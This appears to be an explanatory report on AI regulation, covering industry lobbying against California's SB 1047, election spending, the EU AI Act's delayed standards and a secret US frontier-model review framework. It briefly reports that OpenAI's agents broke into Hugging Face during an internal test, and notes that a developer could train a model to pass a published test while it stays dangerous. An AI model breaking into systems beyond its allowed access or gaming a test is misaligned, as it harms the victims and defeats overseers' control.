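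Official lobbying was a fairly small part of the campaign against SB 1047. OpenAI spent nearly $140,000 lobbying California officials on all subjects in 2024. Google spent a record $10.7 million in the third quarter of that year, but CalMatters (2024) traced most of this to a fight over bills that would have made the company pay for news. Wiener said that Google's efforts against the bill in the Capitol were "not a tidal wave" and took place more online. The opponents had allies in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who publicly urged a veto.

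### Lobbying and elections since then

Spending has grown since 2024. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency companies together spent more than $39 million to influence Californian politics in 2025. Meta spent nearly $30 million of that, including $20 million for a committee to support candidates who favour fewer AI regulations. Anthropic spent just over $200,000 lobbying the state, and OpenAI about $155,000.

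Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that 11 large technology companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, including $7.1 million from Meta. These totals include lobbying in favour of safety rules and lobbying on other subjects, so they don't measure opposition to such rules.

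The purpose of the election money is clearer. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to that network on condition that the money not go to elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million personally.

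Leading the Future told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The tracker Citation Needed found $80.8 million in public filings, which leave out an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. More than a quarter went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that by then, groups favouring more safety regulation had outspent their opponents nationally by nearly $28 million to $22 million.

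In the general election, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Campaign money can still influence legislators when the candidate it backs loses. Catherine Bracy, whose nonprofit TechEquity favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators see a company's war chest and worry that it will be used against them in a future election. This effect would be hard to measure, because a legislator who drops a bill for this reason is unlikely to say so.

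### Overriding the states and delaying the EU

Federal preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned Governor Newsom that 1,000 state bills could create a patchwork of rules, and asked California to align its rules with national and international standards. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz belongs to a group that paid lobbyists $10,000 in early 2026 to work on preemption, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence.

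Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would not have put federal safety rules in their place. OpenAI (2026) took a more moderate position in June 2026, supporting preemption only for frontier safety risks, and only once a comprehensive federal framework existed.

Companies have also pressured the European Union. In 2022, according to *Time*, OpenAI told EU officials that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act, and Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Meta had already withheld some advanced models from Europe in 2024, which opponents of SB 1047 cited as a warning to California.

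### How good are the arguments?

Steamboat owners resisted boiler laws by appealing to property rights. AI companies and their allies rely more on practical objections, some of them quite strong.

**The rules come too early.** Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the best case for this in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). SB 1047 tied developers' duties and liability to guidance from industry and NIST that did not yet exist. A company could therefore face a lawsuit over a test that nobody knew how to run properly. The US Chamber of Commerce also called the requirements "premature" in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

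Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* replies that OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised to do such tests. This is a good answer to the claim that testing was impossible, but a weaker one to the objection about liability, since a company might willingly run an imperfect test and still object to paying damages for the test's flaws. Lofgren's letter is a reason to narrow the bill's liability provisions, but neither it nor Ball's version of the argument rules out a law that makes developers disclose evidence while the standards are unfinished.

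AI companies object to state regulation partly because a frontier model is usually one product for the whole country, so contradictory requirements from fifty states could be very awkward. OpenAI added in 2024 that states would compete with the federal government for the few available experts on weapons risks. That point is persuasive, because California's state government has no equivalent of the federal national laboratories.

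But not all of the 1,000 bills will become law, and laws can differ without conflicting. A developer can often comply with several by following the strictest. State laws can also lead to a common standard, as they did for boilers. OpenAI now uses the term "reverse federalism" for a similar process, in which states adopt similar safeguards and Congress then makes them national. The patchwork argument supports replacing state laws with a federal law that is at least as protective, but not removing them before that law is in place.

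**One argument against regulation is that it will let China overtake the United States.** OpenAI argued in 2024 that California's SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, while a clear federal framework would help America keep its lead and promote democratic values. The strongest version of this argument is the one Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause, applied to countries instead of companies.

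How much a rule affects the race with China, which also regulates generative AI, depends on what the rule delays. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A three-week test before each release would cut the lead to a little over five months, and it would stay there if research continued during the tests. A rule that slowed all American research by 20% would lose them 2.4 months of progress a year and erase the lead in two and a half years. The race is therefore a much stronger argument against a long pause than against testing or incident reports. It also supports security rules, since a rival could close the gap by stealing a model.

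**Small firms can't afford regulation.** A $1 million audit adds 1% to the cost of a $100 million model and 20% to the cost of a $5 million one. SB 1047 exempted the $5 million model, so it would not have required most startups to run tests. Lofgren was concerned about an indirect effect on small companies, which build products on open-weight models that large companies give away. A large company that is liable for what strangers do with its model may stop giving it away. The bill also required a means of shutting a model down, and an entrepreneur might not want to build a business on a model its developer could switch off.

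Exempting small developers also has a drawback. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A legislature can't fully satisfy both objections, because a rule that exempts every small firm will miss any dangerous model one of them builds.

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng thinks it makes more sense to regulate the products that use AI models than the models themselves. He compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. *How should AI be regulated?* describes this view and a related one from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety is not a property of a model. Restrictions built into a model may hinder legitimate users without stopping a determined attacker. As an alternative, the essay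 proposes that governments bring the interested parties together to agree on standards.

The argument is right about many ordinary harms. A model that sorts job applications needs different rules from one that answers medical questions. But the argument works badly for theft and loss of control, which can happen before anyone puts a model to use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when no customer was using them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, adds that restrictions on use are unenforceable if the system is unsafe. A hospital regulator can certify a diagnostic tool, but it can't make criminals seek certification. Lawmakers therefore need rules for both AI systems and their uses.

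### When companies ask for rules

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a Senate committee for a federal agency to license the most capable models. OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 a year later was consistent with this in one respect, because he had asked for federal rules and SB 1047 was a state bill. By 2026 OpenAI accepted state rules too, at least for the time being. Its June policy agenda supported California's SB 53 (a frontier AI law that followed SB 1047), a similar bill in Illinois and New York's RAISE Act.

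That same month Leading the Future, which Brockman had helped fund, was spending millions to defeat a candidate who had helped write the RAISE Act. Brockman's donations were personal, so they don't prove that OpenAI was insincere. But a legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next such law would probably pay more attention to the group's advertisements than to the policy agenda.

OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, asked for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, young users of chatbots and the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four,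 but the endorsement could still influence the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047 at the same stage.

On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for national and international standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight. Countries could then compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reports, and standards that would not protect the leading companies.

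At the same meeting, Amodei agreed that the risks were too big for any one company to manage. Both promised to slow down if necessary, but ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) points out that both companies had released new models in the previous week. The day before, President Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, so Altman was asking for international rules that the US government was unlikely to agree to soon. This made the request less of a commitment, but it also contradicted a president with considerable power over OpenAI's business.

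### Which explanation fits?

Real concern explains some of this behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in was embarrassing, and OpenAI responded by asking for a legal duty to notify the victims of such incidents, which would bind OpenAI itself. Anthropic has supported groups that campaign for stricter rules than most of its industry wants. But concern can't explain all of it, because in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while saying it shared the bill's aims.

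A wish for one predictable rule fits the companies' record better. OpenAI has consistently asked for national rules, and it supports state laws as a step toward a national one. The motive is legitimate, since clear rules also help those who enforce them, but it gives a company a reason to prefer a weak national law to several strong state ones.

Many critics suspect that leading companies want regulation to keep out competitors. Heavy fixed costs would have that effect, but OpenAI asks for rules that cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and exempt startups. Such rules seem poorly suited to blocking small rivals, but they could stop the other large developers from saving money on safety, as in the two-company race, which would also benefit the public. The details could still favour incumbents, for example if the law required expensive security before a new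 company could reach the frontier.

Protection from liability is harder to assess. The federal framework that Lehane outlines includes testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports, but no new right for victims to claim compensation. Following an official standard would also help a company defend itself in court. But OpenAI isn't asking for complete immunity, since its June agenda supports "enforceable accountability" for developers that neglect their safety duties.

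Companies would make mostly the same public statements whichever of these motives they had, so outsiders can't use those statements to tell the motives apart. They can instead compare the bills a company supports with those it opposes. So far, OpenAI has been more willing to accept duties to test and disclose than liability for any harm that follows, and most willing to accept duties that apply equally to its main rivals.

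### Self-driving cars

The self-driving car industry already has detailed safety standards, which makes it a useful test of the argument that AI rules are premature. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, and ANSI/UL 4600 covers the safety of the whole autonomous vehicle. Companies helped write these standards, but the industry resisted when the US Department of Transportation proposed basing regulation on them.

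One safety engineer, who sits on the American voting committees for all three standards, has catalogued the companies' reasons. Some said compulsory standards would stifle innovation, but the standards don't prescribe a technology, and another, SAE J3018, mainly covers the training and conduct of the human driver who supervises a road test. Others said they followed the "spirit" of a standard, but the engineer had never heard a concrete example of a necessary deviation that the standard did not already allow. Companies also asked for rules based only on vehicle tests, which alone can't establish that complicated software is safe.

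The engineer suspects that some companies wanted to be free to cut corners, but also offers the more charitable explanation that lawyers dislike committing a company to anything nobody requires. This is one critic's account, which deliberately simplifies the industry's arguments and does not count how many companies made each one. Even so, it shows that companies can keep objecting to regulation after good standards exist. AI companies that now object because the standards are not ready might object for other reasons once they are.

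New York City made SAE J3018 compulsory for road tests. A government can therefore require compliance with an industry standard even when the industry objects.

### Capture, delay and preparation

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or standards body shifts towards the interests of the firms it is supposed to constrain. Research on capture in AI policy is still thin. For a 2024 paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. In 15 of the interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers consider. Because the interviews record experts' opinions, they can't establish how often companies actually changed a decision.

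Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that the firm is regularly the first outside call senior White House officials make when considering AI policy. These calls don't prove regulatory capture, because officials need to consult people who understand the industry. They are more worrying if officials seldom call anyone who disagrees with the firm.

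The SB 1047 veto shows how hard it is to prove regulatory capture. Newsom did what OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted, and used an argument that the bill's critics had popularised, for regulating uses of AI rather than models. But he rejected OpenAI's central claim, that regulation should be federal, writing in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator. Industry pressure may have weakened and delayed Californian regulation, but it didn't prevent it.

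Support for standards can also be used for or against regulation. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047 cited the lack of standards as a reason to reject it, and the self-driving companies wrote standards without accepting a duty to follow them. But OpenAI has compared common standards for frontier developers to building codes and fire standards, which protect people largely because governments enforce them. Lehane wrote that industry standards should "complement—not replace" federal law, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

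A company's incentive to help finish a safety standard depends on what the law requires in the meantime. A company that wants the law to wait until engineers agree has an incentive to let them keep arguing. If the law already requires developers to disclose their tests and report incidents, and sets a date for stricter rules, the same company gains by helping to finish the standard. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by late September the three companies were planning a joint standards body without government oversight, after a version with federal oversight had stalled. No law set a deadline for the body's work.

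## What happens when a law arrives before the standards it needs?

The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024, asked its standards bodies for the technical detail and set dates for companies to comply. The standards were not ready in time, so in 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the law. That summer the US government forced a leading developer to withdraw two models, although it had no agreed standard for frontier models and no statute written for them.

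### From a legal duty to a presumption of conformity

*AI Act*, the European Commission's official guide to the law of the same name, gives examples of high-risk AI, including systems that sort job applications, score exams, decide who gets a loan or assist in robotic surgery. Articles 9 to 15 of the law set out what these systems must achieve, but only in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. EU product law has left the technical detail to standards in this way since 1985.

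The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the process in a reply to the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request, with a list of the standards it wants and a due date. The bodies are private and can refuse. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request on AI.
2. A committee drafts the standards. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the two bodies set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote.
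3. CEN and CENELEC open the finished draft to public comment, and their national members then vote on it.
4. The Commission assesses the result against a checklist. The standard should agree with the law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that someone else could repeat.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts here, and only for the legal requirements that the standard covers.
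6. The European Parliament or a member state can still object. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

No company has to use a harmonised standard. Without one, the maker of the hiring software must still meet Article 15, but it has to choose its own measure of accuracy and defend that choice in its technical documents, and the regulator may disagree. Most makers of high-risk software can assess their own product whether or not they use a standard. Under Article 43, however, makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can do so only if they have followed an official text. Otherwise they must pay an outside body to assess the product.

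As a fallback, the Commission can write its own technical rules under Article 41, called "common specifications", which carry the same presumption. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

It had also decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not fill even part of the gap, because ISO usually defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act.

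### Two missed deadlines

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission makes its first request, before the Act is final |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission makes a new request, due on 31 August |
| 31 August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
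| 8 July 2026 | The Parliament and the Council sign the postponement |
| 14 October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears in the Official Journal |
| 28 February 2027 | The Commission's request expires |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The second deadline was never realistic. CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and the way they fitted together. The new request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), described the subject as "technically complex and novel" but still allowed only ten weeks.

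That request covers ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. By October 2026 only quality management had a harmonised standard, EN 18286. The maker of the hiring software can now set up its quality management with some legal certainty, but still has no official way to measure whether the software is accurate enough.

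The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which enacted the postponement, is dated 8 July 2026. Its text in the Official Journal records that the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council (the member states' governments) agreed on 29 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers keep up to date, gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date, but the Official Journal is the better authority. The regulation took effect on 27 July, in time to stop the first high-risk duties from starting on 2 August.

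According to the regulation, compliance was more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and because member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on. Finished standards would therefore not have solved the whole problem. The EU suspended only part of the Act. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and the same regulation added a ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent.

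### Should the law wait for the standards?

The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and similar tools. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) puts the delay at no more than 16 months. Once the Commission decided that adequate tools existed, stand-alone systems would have had six months to comply and AI in regulated products would have had a year, according to the CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. The final law sets fixed dates instead.

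The trigger was fairer to companies in one way, since nobody would have had to comply long before the official method appeared. But it would have rewarded companies for delay, which fixed dates do not. If the duties cost a company €1 million a month, each month of argument in committee would have saved it €1 million, until the backstop date.

This works only if companies believe the dates. The EU has moved them once because the standards were late, and a company might reasonably guess that it will do so again. *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* (White, 2026) reports that some European organisations were already arguing that they could not comply effectively without the promised standards. The law does allow them to comply without standards, so their complaint is about the expense of working out what the duties mean and the risk of getting it wrong. Both are greater for a small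 company with no legal department.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed to speed up European standard-setting in general, cutting the average time from six years to four. The proposal would also clarify the rules on common specifications. A six-year project starting from the first AI request in May 2023 would finish in May 2029, after all the high-risk duties have begun. A four-year project would finish in May 2027, soon enough for the new dates but nine months too late for the original date.

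Common specifications may therefore matter more than the faster timetable. If companies knew that the Commission would publish its own text on a set date, they would gain little by delaying the committee's. But the Commission would need engineers who can write a specification, and so far it has shown only that it has people who can review one. A text written without industry might also contain requirements that do not work in practice.

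### The substitute for frontier models

The postponement left in place the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. These rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. By October it had not requested any standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's researchers.

The Code of Practice fills the gap until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission calls the Code comparable to harmonised standards, but the Parliament's researchers point out that only a harmonised standard gives the presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the Code has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can find that evidence insufficient without first having to overturn a legal presumption.

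The standard is still missing, but Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

The part of the Act that had a temporary text started on time, while the part that relied on ten sets of unfinished standards was delayed. This is some evidence that a law can take effect before formal standards exist, provided someone writes a usable substitute. But the substitute was easier to write for frontier models because only a small number of developers train them, whereas the high-risk rules cover schools, banks, police forces and makers of medical devices. The Code was also much quicker to draft because it leaves the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable, to each developer.

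### Who sits on the committee?

The lateness would be easier to accept if the committee's work were open. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accuses the technology industry of dominating the committee. By the group's count, 55% of the 143 members of JTC 21 came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*), while 16% were academics and 9% represented civil society.

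The Commission, however, cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may measure different things, since the questionnaire concerned the committee's working groups and an independent expert in one count could be a consultant in the other. Outsiders can't resolve the difference, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission says it has no official figures either.

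Headcounts are only a rough guide to influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A trade union representative chairs the group on inclusiveness, and a consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation seems only to follow the work. The EU gives these bodies annual grants for their standards work as a whole, from about €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small business. The Commission acknowledges that they still struggle to afford the long projects.

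Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which publish their membership and exclude people with conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that excluding people with conflicts would shut out every company that makes AI systems, and much of the technical knowledge with them. That is a fair objection to the exclusion rule but not to publishing names, because an expert from a software company can contribute just as much if the public knows who employs them.

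### The Ombudsman's decision

The campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the complaint. In 2016, in a case about building materials, the court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how standards bodies draft these standards. In 2024 it held that the public interest in reading harmonised standards overrides the reasons for refusing access to them.

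The Commission argued that the second ruling covers only finished standards. It said that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so minutes, agendas and experts' contributions are not part of the law. It added that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Both organisations' rules keep working documents internal, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what.

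Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied at first. In an April 2026 letter to the European Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

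The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It credits the Commission with real checks on the standards bodies and a meaningful review of the results, but encourages it to press those bodies to be more transparent and suggests how. The Ombudsman announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

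Although the Commission thus broke no rule of good administration, the public can't follow the experts' argument while the outcome is still open. Anyone may comment on a finished draft, but by then the experts have made choices such as which kind of error an accuracy test should count, and someone who wasn't at the meetings may not realise there was a choice. Private meetings let experts change their minds and admit that a method has failed. Publishing agendas, members' employers and the reasons for major decisions would still preserve most of that frankness.

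### Do companies write the rules in the meantime?

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when a standard is missing, companies end up writing the rules. If a law uses a general word such as "accuracy" and the body that should define it is late, a company still needs a definition to certify its product, so it writes its own. When somebody is harmed, courts and regulators look for a benchmark and find only the company's documents. The company's definition can then become the working meaning of the law.

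The essay asks readers to imagine a government agency that uses AI to screen benefit claims for fraud. Invented numbers show how much depends on the definition. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the system catches 900 of them but also flags 5% of the 99,000 honest ones:

99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950 honest claimants flagged

The system judges 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly, so its maker can truthfully call it 95% accurate. But about 85% of the 5,850 people it flags are innocent, and a system that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate. A useful standard would have to specify which figure counts and set a limit on it, and that choice determines whether the product passes.

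The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to score the risk of fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately those with immigrant parents. *Just Security* argues that there was no outside limit on errors to force a correction before the harm built up. A limit would probably have helped, but only if someone had measured the errors and had the power to stop the system.

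The essay's American example is an older law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. It forbids hiring practices that cause unjustified disparities between groups such as races or sexes, but does not say how to measure a disparity. Federal agencies supplied a method in 1978, designed for paper tests. They have never written an equivalent for machine learning, so companies that sell AI hiring tools are filling in the details themselves. Canada's proposed AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, left its key definitions to later regulations. Critics objected that they could not judge a law whose real rules did not exist yet, and the bill died in 2025.

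A good test for any rule, proposed in a *Just Security* essay, is whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. The high-risk part of the AI Act mostly fails this test for now. But the essay goes a little too far when it concludes that companies are already setting the legal standard. A court can reject a company's definition, much as Judge Hand rejected the tug owners' custom of sailing without radios, and the essay concedes that companies bear this risk. The duties have also been postponed, so nobody has to certify a hiring tool under the Act before December 2027. What companies write before then is preparation, though it could become industry custom by the time a regulator reads it.

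The essay suggests that lawyers and engineers should draft such laws together, and gives an example of what goes wrong when they don't. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to allow effective human oversight, but the most accurate system may be the one that people understand least. Neither article specifies which requirement takes priority, so the engineers on a standards committee would have to decide a question that the legislature avoided.

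### Does a later date solve anything?

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the postponement mostly just added time, because the Act's problems lie in its design. The same standards are supposed to work for healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one may be almost useless for another. Some products need assessments under several EU laws, and few assessment bodies are qualified to do them all. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it at the new deadline.

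Raposo considers parts of the Act excessive and is not asking for stricter rules. But Raposo doubts that confusing rules protect anyone's rights, since uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it.

The criticism of general standards is the strongest part of this argument, and more time will not resolve it. An accuracy standard for every high-risk system can require a company to choose a suitable measure and justify it, but it can hardly set one error rate for both exam marking and surgery. The maker of the hiring software may therefore still have to choose its own figure after the committee finishes its work. Separate standards for each sector would be more useful but take even more of the experts' time.

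Raposo makes a weaker objection to the Act's compute threshold, which is that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model exceeds it. This is weaker because those are the developers the threshold is meant to cover. The greater difficulty is that a regulator may have to rely on what those developers report.

The extra time has also helped somewhat. EN 18286 entered the Official Journal six weeks after Raposo's essay appeared. But the delay harms people outside the companies and the Commission. A job applicant whom a faulty tool rejects in early 2027 will have to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection. Under the original timetable, the tool's maker would already have had to test it and keep records that the applicant's lawyer could ask about.

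### Washington acts without a published rule

At the start of 2026, the US had no federal law on frontier AI and no standard that models had to meet, though a few states had passed laws. The federal government relied on agreements with developers that let its evaluators test models before and after release. In May the Commerce Department signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

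In June President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

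Export control laws let the government require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners. Congress wrote them mainly for weapons and industrial goods, and they give officials wide discretion. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules on public consultation and from the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court. A company ordered to get a licence has little choice but to obey before negotiating.

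On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the terms from press reports and a source familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, without clearly defining either phrase. The June order had already allowed the benchmarks for selecting models to be secret, and left the selection to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. Officials from across the administration are responsible for the review itself.

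Outsiders can't be sure of even the framework's basic terms. Nolan reports that companies may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, while SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that the government expects access at least 30 days before. The difference would matter to a developer planning a launch. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

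### What the secrecy costs

The great advantage of acting without a standard is speed. The Commerce Department took two models off the market while the EU was still waiting for its first AI standard. If those models were about to help someone attack a power grid, waiting for a committee to write a standard would have been unreasonable. The framework may also cover harm from models before they are released, which rules on release often miss. During the review, companies must reportedly keep the model in a secure environment, log all access and limit their own employees' use of it. Such precautions could matter, since OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model.

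But nobody outside can say how much safety the government gained, because it has published no finding about the two Anthropic models for others to examine. After 19 days Anthropic may have fixed a serious fault, or officials may have decided that the danger was smaller than they had thought. Other developers can't learn from the case without knowing which of these happened.

Secret criteria also weaken a company's incentive to become safer. Suppose a failed review would cost a developer $100 million in delays, and a safeguard costs $20 million. If the criteria are public and the safeguard clearly meets one of them, it might cut the chance of failing from 60% to 10%. That saves an expected $50 million, so the developer buys the safeguard. If the developer can only guess what the reviewers care about, it might expect the safeguard to cut the chance from 40% to 30%. The expected saving is then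 $10 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer doesn't buy it and might gain more by hiring people who know the officials.

The other danger is unequal treatment. Without published criteria, nobody can check whether two companies with similar models get similar decisions. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, according to Nolan's source, and smaller developers fear that the rules will favour those companies. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This frees their makers from the review, but customers may prefer models that the government has examined. The framework would also leave out the Chinese open-weight models that Washington worries about most.

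Critics with very different politics, who would disagree about how strict the rules should be, all want to read them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, said the rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". OpenAI's Chris Lehane had asked for defined criteria and timelines before the August meeting. These complaints don't prove that officials have treated a company unfairly.

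The government has a legitimate reason to keep some things secret. A published test for hacking ability could reveal to an enemy what American evaluators can detect, and a developer could train its model to pass the test even though the model was still dangerous. Schools face the same problem, so they publish the syllabus but not the exam questions. The administration could likewise name the hazards it tests for, say who makes the decision and how long it may take, and give the developer reasons, while keeping the test questions classified. The EU also keeps its committees' minutes private, but it has to let people read the resulting standard.

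Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to take over the work so that the public can see and question it. Such a law could still let officials suspend a model immediately in an emergency, with the suspension lapsing after 30 days unless they publish their reasons. Under that rule, the Commerce Department could have withdrawn Anthropic's models for the same 19 days.

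## Can the law enforce safety rules that companies or private bodies write?

California makes AI developers publish their own safety rules and can fine developers that break them. A legislature can also give private rules legal force by supervising an industry's own regulator, licensing private firms to check developers, or licensing the engineers who approve a model.

A hypothetical case helps compare these designs. A developer has promised not to release any model that raises novices' scores on a test of planning a biological attack by more than 20 percentage points. In the company's trial, a new model raises scores by 30 points. Each month of delay would cost $100 million, so managers drop the highest-scoring volunteers from the analysis, report an increase of 15 points and release the model.

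| Design | Who writes the rules | Who checks the report | Who punishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
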